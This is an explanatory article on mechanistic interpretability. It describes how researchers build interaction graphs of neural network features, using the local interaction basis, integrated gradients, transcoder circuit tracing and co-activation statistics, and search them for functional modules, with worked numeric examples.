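# Finding modules in neural networks from interactions measured on data

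## Why look for modules in measured interactions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes slightly, example by example, until the outputs come out right. People don't design the steps the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and they can't simply read them from the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. One approach uses a method from the study of social and biological networks. It represents the neural network as a graph, with an edge between two parts if they affect each other or act together on real inputs, and uses an algorithm to look for groups whose members interact mostly among themselves. Researchers hope that each group does one job, so that a person can study it separately.

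### Neurons and features

A *layer* takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each position in the output list is a *neuron*, and its value for a given input is the neuron's *activation*. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron "fires" when the result is above zero. A layer of *d* neurons turns each input into a point in a *d*-dimensional *activation space*. Transformers, the usual design for language models, alternate these layers, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

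A neuron often stands for more than one thing, in which case it is called *polysemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. However, the inputs that make a neuron fire are weak evidence of what it stands for. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a 2021 experiment in which the inputs that most excited a random direction in activation space formed a coherent-looking pattern about as often as the inputs that most excited a trained neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interfering with it changes the model's behaviour on both.

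The best-known explanation for this mixing is *superposition*. If a network represents more properties than it has neurons, then, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, each property cannot have its own neuron. Sharing neurons is tolerable as long as only a few of the properties are present at any one time, because they then rarely interfere with each other.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough neurons for every property it tracks. Suppose a layer has two neurons and tracks two properties, how French a text is (*f*) and how much it looks like program code (*c*). If one neuron carries *f* + *c* and the other *f* − *c*, both are polysemantic, but half the sum of their activations gives *f* exactly, and half the difference gives *c*. The two properties have separate directions in activation space, at right angles to each other, but those directions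 don't line up with the neurons. Polysemantic units also appear in models with capacity to spare. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause, limited capacity or misaligned directions, contributes in a trained model.

For this reason, interpretability researchers talk about *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in a layer's activations that researchers treat as a single variable of the computation. The simplest case is a single neuron. "How French the text is", from the example above, is also a feature.

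The choice of node matters when drawing a graph. A neuron that takes part in two functions has strong edges to the other participants in both, so it connects two groups that may have nothing else in common. An algorithm that puts every node in exactly one group has to leave this neuron out of one of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts of a network. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. A basis is sparse if few of its units matter for any one computation, and sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions at a time. Neurons therefore remain a defensible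 choice of node, though they are not a safe default.

### Communities and modules

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and in a weighted graph every edge carries a number for its strength. (The word "weight" does double duty here. A network's weights are its trained multipliers; the weight of an edge is whatever strength the investigator has assigned to it, by whatever method.)

In an example graph with six nodes, edges of strength 5 join nodes 1, 2 and 3 to one another and nodes 4, 5 and 6 to one another, and a single edge of strength 0.5 joins nodes 3 and 4. The obvious place to cut this graph is the weak edge, and a community-detection algorithm would cut it there too. Graphs of real networks have thousands of nodes and no obvious place to cut, so the algorithms look for a division that does well on some score, commonly *modularity*, which is the share of edge weight inside the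 groups minus the share expected by chance.

A community-detection algorithm returns groups of nodes called *communities*. A *module* is a group of nodes that carries out a function separable from the rest of the network. Despite its name, the modularity score grades communities and doesn't measure function. The algorithm will usually return communities even when the edges are random. Even when the edges aren't random, a community may not be a module. For example, suppose the edges record which neurons are active together, and some of the data is in French. The neurons for French grammar, French place names and accented letters may all end up in one community because French text activates them all, though they do three different jobs and never pass anything to one another.

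*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an idealised case in which the overall task needs every sub-task, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one. Real networks will fall short of that, but if a community is to count as a module, removing it should still do damage, and the damage should be specific.

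### Weights against measured interactions

The easiest edges to get are the network's own weights, and a graph built from them without any data is called a *weight graph*. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) joins neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. It finds that trained image classifiers often divide into groups more cleanly than copies with randomly shuffled weights, and takes this as a reason to hope, but not as proof, that networks are in some sense modular. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), says the trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

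The problem with a weight graph is that a weight measures how strongly one neuron *could* affect another, whether or not it ever does. An *interaction graph* takes its edge weights from running the network on data. For example, suppose neurons A and B both feed neuron T, which fires and matters for the output. Neuron C feeds neuron U, which feeds only neuron V, whose bias is −100.

| Edge | Network weight | What happens on the data | In the weight graph | In the interaction graph |
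|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to T | 5 | A never fires | strong (5) | absent (0) |
| B to T | 0.5 | B fires at 8 and adds 4 to T | weak (0.5) | strong (4) |
| C to U | 5 | C fires at 2 and adds 10 to U, but V never fires | strong (5) | absent, if the measure counts later effects |

To see why the last row has a condition, suppose U's activation is 10 and its weight to V is 5. Then V receives 50, which is too little to overcome the bias of −100, so C has no effect on the output. A measurement that stops at U still gives a contribution of 10. We have to either follow the effect further or remove dead ends like U before measuring. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) remove them first. Working backwards from the output, they drop directions that barely vary over the dataset or have no influence on the next layer, then compute edges between the remaining directions.

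Weights are arbitrary in other ways too. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. For example, if you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function but its weight graph changes. The neuron's measured contribution to the next layer stays the same, since its activation is ten times larger and its outgoing weights are ten times smaller. But the edges into the neuron grow tenfold even in a simple interaction graph, because its activation is now in different units, so someone still has to choose the units sensibly.

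Interactions measured on data can still be misleading. If neurons G and H always have the same activation and feed the same target with weights of 100 and −100, their contributions cancel. Yet the weight graph shows two large edges, as does an interaction graph measured one neuron at a time. Only a change of coordinates fixes this. If the two features are instead the sum and the difference of G and H, the sum has zero weight to the target, and the difference carries all the weight but is always zero. The local interaction basis is an attempt to find such coordinates automatically for every layer.

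Ordinary training narrows the gap between the weight graph and the interaction graph. It often includes a penalty on large weights, and nothing counteracts that penalty for weights that never affect the output, so they tend to shrink towards zero. The weight graph also has the advantage of not depending on a choice of dataset. An interaction graph describes the network only on the inputs used to measure it, so it will not show a mechanism for reading Latin verse if the dataset contains no Latin verse.

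### The hope of understanding a network in parts

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, whether of an engine, a program or a neural network, as three steps: breaking the thing into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. Modules would make the second step manageable. A thousand features have 499,500 possible pairs. If the features are divided into twenty groups of fifty, there are 24,500 pairs within the groups, plus the few edges between groups, and one person can work on one group without keeping the other nineteen in mind.

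A trained network is not guaranteed to split into modules like this, but Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues give a heuristic argument that training should favour networks that do. It starts from the freedom just described, that one can often change weights without changing behaviour. Two such freedoms may be independent, or one may limit the other. If the error of a network with three weights is $w_1^2$, then at its minimum $w_2$ and $w_3$ can each take any value, whatever the other is. If the error of a network with two weights is $w_1^2 w_2^2$, then starting from zero one can move either weight alone, but moving both raises the error. Freedoms in different modules can limit each other only if the modules interact. Other things being equal, a network of weakly interacting modules should therefore have more freedom overall. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models with such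 freedoms learn, predicts a bias towards solutions with more freedom.

Other things may well not be equal. The same paper acknowledges that modularity might reduce freedom in some way the argument leaves out, or that real networks might have no modular solution that performs well. The argument is therefore little more than a reason to look for modules.

### Testing a group by removing it

The basic test of what a group does is *ablation*, which means removing the group from the computation, usually by setting its activations to zero, and running the network again on the same inputs to see what changes. Some papers call this a "lesion", after the brain damage from which neurologists infer what the damaged tissue did. Zeroing any fifty neurons might impair the network, so the result means little without a control, typically a random group of the same size. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery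 Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons whose removal disrupts a language model's predictions after the article "an", whereas removing six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged.

A group is *necessary* if removing it changes the output. It is *sufficient* within a stated part of the network, such as the MLP neurons in the same layers, if the output survives when everything else in that part is removed. Running both tests is useful because when two groups do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and testing only for necessity would then wrongly dismiss both.

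One can also ablate a single edge, such as the one from feature *j* to feature *i* in the next layer. To do this, one computes the next layer twice, once with *j* set to zero and once with *j* intact. One then takes the value of *i* from the first result and all other values from the second, and runs the rest of the network from there, so that only *i* loses its input from *j*. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of ablation can push the network into a state that no real input would produce. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the ablated part.

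A full study goes through six steps, and a poor choice at any of them can spoil the ones after it:

1. Choose the nodes, which may be neurons or features in some other coordinates.
2. Measure the edges, by how much one node affects another or by how often two nodes act together.
3. Settle on a score for how cleanly a division separates the graph.
4. Threshold the edges, so that thousands of negligible ones don't drown the rest, and rescale those that remain if the score calls for it.
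5. Search for a division that scores well, and check that it beats what chance would give.
6. Test the communities, by comparing them with functions already known or by ablating them.

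## Edges that measure how one feature affects another

An edge can measure how much of a feature's activation in one layer came from a particular feature in the layer before. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues built interaction graphs with such edges in 2024 at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They first change the coordinates of every layer to the local interaction basis (LIB), because the edges depend on the coordinates. The new coordinates become the nodes of the graph. They then measure the edges with integrated gradients, a method that divides an output among the inputs that produced it.

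### Choosing the nodes

The change of coordinates starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in activation space along which a layer's activations vary most over the dataset, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues subtract the average activation, rotate the coordinates to line up with these directions, and drop any direction in which the activations barely vary. If neurons G and H always have the same activation, as in the earlier example, their difference has no variance and is dropped. Finally, they *whiten* the activations by dividing the coordinate along each remaining direction by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate a variance of 1.

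For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions, *p* with a standard deviation of 10 and *q* with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the next layer has a single feature *y* = 0.3*p* + 8*q*. By weight alone, *q* matters about 27 times as much as *p*. Whitening replaces the two directions with *u* = *p*/10 and *v* = *q*/0.5, which gives *y* = 3*u* + 4*v*, so they matter about equally on the data.

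Whitening takes no account of the next layer, and a direction can vary a great deal without affecting anything. The method therefore uses gradients to find the directions that affect the next layer. A gradient is the change in an output per unit of a small change in an input, so the gradient of *y* is 3 with respect to *u* and 4 with respect to *v*. The *Jacobian* is the table of all the gradients between two layers, with a row for each feature in the later layer and a column for each direction in the earlier one. In a nonlinear network it differs from input to input, so the method computes it for every data point and stacks the results into one tall table. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of this table finds the direction along which a small step changes the next layer most across all the data, then the next strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the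 *singular vectors*, and the *singular value* of each measures the strength of its effect.

In the example, every row of the stacked table is (3, 4). The strongest direction is 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*, with a singular value of 5. The direction at right angles to it, 0.8*u* − 0.6*v*, has a singular value of 0, because a step along it raises *y* by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 through *u* and lowers it by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 through *v*. The method drops this direction and multiplies the other by its singular value, which gives 3*u* + 4*v*, which equals *y*, so the two directions that affected *y* are replaced by one feature with one edge. If *y* also passed through a ReLU that was off for half the inputs, half the rows would be (0, 0) and the singular value of 5 would fall to about 3.5.

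In symbols, let $J_{ij}(x)$ be the gradient of feature *i* in the next layer with respect to whitened direction *j*, on input *x*, and let there be *n* inputs. The singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x)$$

and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The whole change of coordinates for a layer with activations $\mathbf{f}$ is

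$$\hat{\mathbf{f}} = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, D^{-1/2}\, U\, H\, \mathbf{f}$$

The factors act from right to left. *H* subtracts the mean, *U* rotates to the principal components, $D^{-1/2}$ whitens them and drops those with almost no variance, *V* rotates to the singular vectors, and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ multiplies by the singular values.

The activations must be whitened before the second rotation. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues explain in their theory of the method that whitened activations vary equally in every direction, so no rotation can make them correlated again. Without whitening, the second rotation would bring back the correlations that the first removed.

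The method also has to choose the later features before it can compute gradients to them, so it works from the last layer to the first. In the last layer, it applies only the centring and the PCA rotation. This order also lets it remove dead ends, such as neuron U in the earlier table, and any directions that feed only them.

The final scaling sets each feature's units. As with the rescaled ReLU neuron earlier, these units affect the edges into the feature but not the edges out of it. So if a feature hardly affects the next layer, multiplying by its small singular value shrinks its incoming edges. The network's original units no longer matter. Stretching or mixing a layer's coordinates, and undoing the change in the next weights, gives the same features up to sign, unless two eigenvalues are equal. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proved this for an earlier *global* version, which uses gradients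 to the final layer instead of the next one. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tried both versions, got similar graphs, and kept the local one because it takes less compute.

If all the layers are linear, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues prove that each LIB feature has an edge to at most one feature in the next layer. There is no such proof for nonlinear layers. For a single data point, the SVD gives the sparsest possible interactions. But Jacobians differ between data points, and the researchers call the SVD of the stacked Jacobians a guess at the best compromise.

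A more basic limit is that a layer of *d* neurons can have at most *d* LIB features. A change of coordinates can separate properties that just don't line up with the neurons, like French text and program code in the earlier example, but not properties in superposition, which outnumber the neurons. The authors assumed there were no more features than neurons to keep the method simple, and later suspected that this was why LIB did not help much with language models.

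### Measuring the edges

Attribution is easy when a layer is linear. If *y* = 3*u* + 4*v*, then *u* contributes three times its activation and *v* contributes four times its own. In a nonlinear layer the gradient depends on where one measures it. Integrated gradients takes the average gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations, and multiplies it by the activation. The attribution of feature *i* in the next layer to feature *j* on input *x* is

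$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial F_i(\mathbf{z})}{\partial z_j}\right]_{\mathbf{z}=\alpha\,\mathbf{f}(x)} d\alpha$$

where *F* is the function that computes the next layer from this one, and α runs from 0 (all activations zero) to 1 (the actual activations).

Suppose the next layer has one feature, *F* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*). On an input where *a* and *b* are both 1, they stay equal along the line from zero, so 2*a* − *b* is positive, the ReLU is on, and the gradient is 2 for *a* and −1 for *b*. Multiplying by the activations gives attributions of 2 and −1, which sum to the output, 1. On an input where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, 2*a* − *b* is negative all along the line, so both gradients and both attributions are zero.

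| Input (*a*, *b*) | Output | Attribution to *a* | Attribution to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Root mean square of the two | | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The gradient did not change along either line, because scaling *a* and *b* together can't change the sign of 2*a* − *b*. The same is true of any ReLU layer without biases, so for these layers Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues skip the integral and use the gradient at the actual activations. They also use this shortcut as an approximation for the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

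One could instead ablate each feature and measure how much the output falls. On the input (1, 1), zeroing *a* lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Zeroing *b* raises it from 1 to 2, an effect of −1. These effects sum to 0, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients give attributions that do sum to the output, a property called *completeness*.

Attributions that satisfy completeness can still differ, because they depend on the path. Suppose we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising *a* first. The output rises to 2, then falls to 1 when we raise *b*, so *a* gets 2 and *b* gets −1. If we raise *b* first, the output stays at 0, and raising *a* then lifts it to 1, so *a* gets 1 and *b* gets 0.

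Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post by the LIB authors, argues for the straight line. Completeness and three other standard requirements leave only methods that follow a path or average over several paths. The other three are that the attributions depend only on the function the network computes, that an input with no effect gets zero attribution, and that the attributions of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the attributions. The post adds a fifth requirement, that if we rotate the coordinates so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit, since every other coordinate is zero. Only the straight line stays on that axis, and any other path can give credit to a direction that was not active. This requirement matters for hidden layers because we can choose their coordinates. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients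 Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) derives integrated gradients, the straight-line method, from four different sets of axioms.

The axiomatic argument depends on accepting its axioms. One commenter on the Apollo Research post saw no reason to care about the gradient at zero and didn't think completeness was worth wanting. Someone replied tentatively that attributions with no bound on their total hardly seem to be attributions. The objection about the gradient matters little for ReLU layers without biases, because their gradient near zero is the same as the gradient at the actual activations. The objection about completeness is harder to answer, especially since the edges of a LIB graph lose completeness anyway when averaged over a dataset.

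A more practical reason to prefer integrated gradients is that they take less computation when there are many edges to measure. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 768 neurons at each point in its main pathway. Ablating every edge between two layers one at a time, and measuring the effect on the model's final error, takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 runs for each input. Integrated gradients need 768 backward passes for each step along the line, and often one step is enough. Ablation takes less computation when measuring only a single edge.

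Both methods give each feature its own number, so the edges don't show whether two features matter only in combination.

### Averaging over a dataset

An interaction graph needs one number per edge, not one per edge for every input. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues use the root mean square, which means squaring the attributions, averaging them over the dataset and taking the square root:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

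For the two inputs in the table, this gives edges of $\sqrt{(2^2+0^2)/2} = 1.41$ from *a* and $\sqrt{((-1)^2+0^2)/2} = 0.71$ from *b*.

Attributions with opposite signs would cancel in a plain average. LIB features can be negative because the method subtracts the mean. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −3) both give an output of 1. The attributions to *a* and *b* are 2 and −1 on the first input, and −2 and 3 on the second. For *a*, the plain average is 0 and the root mean square is 2. The average wrongly suggests that *a* has no effect, since zeroing *a* changes the output from 1 to 0 on the first input and from 1 to 3 on the second.

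Averaging absolute values would also prevent this cancellation, but the root mean square gives more weight to rare, strong interactions. If one feature contributes 10 to another on one input in 10,000 and nothing otherwise, the mean absolute value is 0.001 and the root mean square is 0.1. This helps find modules that the network uses on only a few inputs, if the threshold for keeping an edge is low enough.

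Because of the squaring, the edges 1.41 and 0.71 no longer sum to anything meaningful (the average output was 0.5). They are also both positive, so the graph doesn't show that *a* excites the target and *b* inhibits it. Apollo Research defends the squaring by saying that it only wanted to know whether an interaction is strong or weak, so that it could look for modules. It had found no case in which an obviously important interaction got an edge of zero, at least in well-chosen coordinates such as LIB.

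In a transformer, each feature has a separate activation at every token position (a token is a word or part of a word), and attention lets a feature at one position affect features at later ones. The graph has only one node per feature, so the formula has to combine positions as well as inputs. Writing *t* for the position of the source, *s* for the position of the target and *T* for the number of positions, the edge is

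$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{nT}\sum_x\sum_{s=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{(i,s),(j,t)}(x)\right)^2}$$

The graph sums contributions over source positions before squaring, so they can still cancel. If feature *j* adds 3 to feature *i* when it is active at the second word of a sentence and subtracts 1 when it is active at the fifth, the net contribution is 2. If it adds 3 and subtracts 3, the net contribution is 0. This is reasonable for measuring *j*'s total effect on *i*, but it hides cases where the network compares two positions and they match.

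Computing gradients for every pair of positions takes a lot of compute. The LIB method reduces this with stochastic sources, a trick from physics. It multiplies the target at each position by a random sign, +1 or −1, adds the results and computes the gradient of that one sum. If the contributions at two target positions are *A* and *B*, the square of the sum is *A*² + *B*² plus or minus 2*AB*. The last term averages to zero over many random draws, leaving the sum of squares required by the formula. One draw per input was enough in practice, since a second draw takes as much compute as a new input and provides less information. The method uses the same trick for the Jacobians when choosing the LIB features, a step that still took about 24 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small on 500 stretches of text.

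### Biases and layer norm

The straight line in integrated gradients starts at zero, and completeness requires the output there to be zero too, but a bias can make it nonzero. For example, if *F* = ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 1), the output is 1 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and this 1 can't be attributed to either feature. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues therefore add an extra coordinate to every layer that always equals 1, and turn the biases into weights on it. On the input (1, 1), the attributions are now 2 to *a*, −1 to *b* and 1 to the constant, which sum to the output, 2. The extra coordinate also makes subtracting the mean a linear operation, so the subtraction can be included in the change of coordinates as *H*.

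It is less clear that zero is the right starting point. With a sigmoid, another common nonlinear function, an input of zero gives an output of 0.5, so completeness fails even without biases. One could start from the average activation instead, but the average of one layer usually doesn't map to the average of the next. For example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*) gives 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1), so the average output is 0.5, but it gives 0 for the average input (0.5, 1). Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a starting point.

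*Layer norm* causes a different problem. This step, which most transformers apply before each attention and MLP layer, divides every activation at a position by the standard deviation of all the activations there. Changing one activation therefore changes all the outputs. Every input feature has an edge to every output feature, which makes more than half a million edges per layer norm in GPT-2 small, even if the step only rescales the activations. An algorithm looking for groups would receive a densely connected graph for a step that does hardly any computation.

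Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues solve this by making the variance its own node. They split layer norm into a step that computes the variance and passes everything else along unchanged, and a step that does the division. They also leave the variance out of the LIB transformation so that it doesn't get mixed with other directions. Each feature then needs two edges in each step, one to its own copy and one connecting it with the variance, which makes about 3,000 edges in all for 768 features. When they did this in GPT-2 small, the layer-norm edges were mostly one-to-one, apart from those to and from the variance. The strongest influence on the variance came from a feature marking the first position in the text, where GPT-2's activations are unusually large.

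This makes the graph much sparser, but the variance node becomes a hub that still connects any two features, and anyone searching for communities has to account for that. The alternative, used for the graphs below, is to hold the variance fixed and ignore what changes it.

### Graphs for a single prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace how a language model arrives at one next word. Unlike LIB, their method uses the features of a *transcoder* as nodes. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce what the model's MLP layers do, using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because there can be far more features than neurons, a transcoder can represent properties in superposition. Their transcoders are *cross-layer*, meaning that each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer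 and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model.

The transcoder copies the MLP layers imperfectly. A small 18-layer model with its MLP layers replaced by the largest transcoder in the study predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study a given prompt, the method therefore adds the transcoder's errors back in as fixed corrections. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The patched model then reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

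After this freezing, everything between one transcoder feature and the next is linear, which makes the edges simple. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from *s* to *t*, including those through attention. If the source has an activation of 3 and the combined weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. It is the gradient times the activation, as in LIB, but no path has to be chosen because the gradient is the same everywhere. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function, apart from any constant terms. The graph also has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible next tokens. A feature gets a separate node for each position where it is active, and its edges can skip layers, whereas LIB edges only join neighbours.

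Because the attention patterns are frozen, the edges show what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended there. For example, the 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. The authors suspect that "National" mainly affected the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

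Interfering with the features can test the effects that the edges do include. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. Its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which combines the last digit of 9 + 9 with the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so the match with 9 + 9 may be partly luck. Across prompts, interventions were reported to agree broadly with the graphs, with some deviations.

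An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Similar features are then grouped by hand. None of the automatic clustering methods tried, including clustering by the features' edges, produced all the groupings needed. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs of this kind for other models that have transcoders, and lets users run their own interventions.

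### From one prompt to many

A graph for one prompt can differ greatly from a graph averaged over a dataset. In the ReLU example, the input (1, 1) has edges of 2 and −1, and the input (0, 1) has no edges. The averaged edges, 1.41 and 0.71, match neither. A single-prompt graph keeps the signs and the sums, so one can trace how a particular answer was produced, but it omits mechanisms the prompt doesn't use. The averaged graph includes every mechanism the dataset uses often or strongly enough, but it doesn't show which of them work at the same time.

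For LIB, a single input would not even be enough to choose the nodes. Apollo Research points out that the direction that mattered in a layer on one input is always the direction of the activation vector itself. Every input would then have its own feature. We need many inputs to see which directions the network reuses. Transcoders avoid this problem because they learn their features from a large dataset beforehand, and the prompt only determines which ones are active.

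Ameisen and colleagues also tried to build a graph that holds for all prompts. They started with *virtual weights*, which measure how strongly one feature's output would feed another's input directly, without passing through attention. A virtual weight is the same on every prompt. But as in any weight graph, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, because millions of features share the same pathway. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights were to features with no clear relation to games.

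To filter these out, the authors multiply the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how the two activations go together on real text. One version is the *expected residual attribution* (ERA), the average contribution of *i* to *j*, counting only positions where *j* is active. Another, the *target-weighted* version (TWERA), gives more weight to positions where *j* is strongly active:

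$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij} \qquad\qquad V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 positions, *i* has an activation of 4 in ten, *j* has an activation of 5 in twenty, and both are active in five. With a virtual weight of 2, the ERA is (5 × 4/1,000) × 2 = 0.04. For the TWERA, the average of $a_i a_j$ is 5 × 20/1,000 = 0.1 and the average of $a_j$ is also 0.1, so the TWERA is (0.1/0.1) × 2 = 2. The ERA is small mainly because both features are rare. The TWERA divides by the target's average activation, so a rare target can still have strong edges. If the two features were never active together, both measures would be zero, whatever the virtual weight.

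Both measures use plain averages. That would be a mistake in LIB, but it works here because transcoder activations are never negative and a virtual weight never changes sign, so the contributions along one edge can't cancel. Inhibition is still a problem, because if *i* is good at switching *j* off, the two are rarely active together and the filter removes the edge.

With TWERA, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But TWERA ranked some connections highly almost entirely because the two features were active at the same time, even though their virtual weights were extremely small.

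## Edges that measure which units act together

Measuring influence requires a gradient or an ablation. It takes less computation to run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and join two units if they tend to be active on the same inputs. These edges have no direction and can join any two units, including units in the same layer or in distant layers. But as with some of the TWERA connections, a strong edge may mean only that two units are active at the same time.

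### Correlated activations

The Pearson correlation is the usual measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, −1 if the line falls, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Hod and colleagues instead use the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the activations' ranks, because networks are nonlinear and there is no particular reason to expect a straight-line relation between two neurons. For example, if one neuron's activations on four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another's are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their Pearson correlation is 0.82 and their Spearman correlation is 1.

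Hod and colleagues also use the activations before the ReLU, which can be negative. Suppose that on four inputs neuron A has the values −3, −2, −1 and 4, and neuron B has −1, −2, −3 and 4. After the ReLU both have 0, 0, 0 and 4, so they are perfectly correlated. Before it, their Spearman correlation is only 0.2, because they move in opposite directions on the first three inputs. Hod and colleagues expect that how negative a neuron is gives some information about whether the feature it detects might be present, especially in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The next layer never receives these negative values, though, so the edges partly depend on differences that the rest of the network can't use.

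In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, the nodes are *channels*, each holding the outputs of one filter at every position. Hod and colleagues reduce each channel to one number per image by summing the absolute values of its activations. This loses much of the information in the negative values, since a channel with −5 everywhere gets the same number as a channel with 5 everywhere.

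Finally, they square the correlation because their clustering algorithm needs non-negative edge weights. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both become 0.81, so a neuron that detects daylight and one that detects darkness get as strong an edge as two daylight detectors. This may be what we want if the two neurons belong to one mechanism for judging brightness, but the graph no longer shows that they respond in opposite ways.

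The alternative is to keep the sign and use a clustering method that can handle negative edges. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, does this with Pearson correlations over 1,000 contexts. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) correlates activations over the tokens of a single text, so each text has its own graph. It calls the result "functional connectivity", a term from neuroscience.

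### Features that fire together

Features from a sparse autoencoder are zero most of the time, so one can simply ask how often two of them fire together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this for about 16,000 features in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut each into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two features as firing together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block. They turned the counts into edge weights with the *phi coefficient*:

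$$\phi = \frac{Nc - ab}{\sqrt{a(N-a)\,b(N-b)}}$$

Here *N* is the total number of blocks, *a* and *b* are the numbers of blocks where the first and second features fire, respectively, and *c* is the number where both fire. If the features are independent, *c* is about *ab*/*N* and phi is about 0. Phi is the Pearson correlation of two variables that can only be 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues also tried four other measures. One is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of blocks where both features fire by the number where at least one does. Another is the simple matching coefficient, the share of blocks where the two features agree, by both firing or both staying silent. The differences are easy to see in an example with 10,000 blocks:

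| Pair of features | Phi | Jaccard | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires in 100 blocks, both in 50 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Each fires in 100 blocks, never together | −0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Each fires in 9,000 blocks, both in 8,100 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

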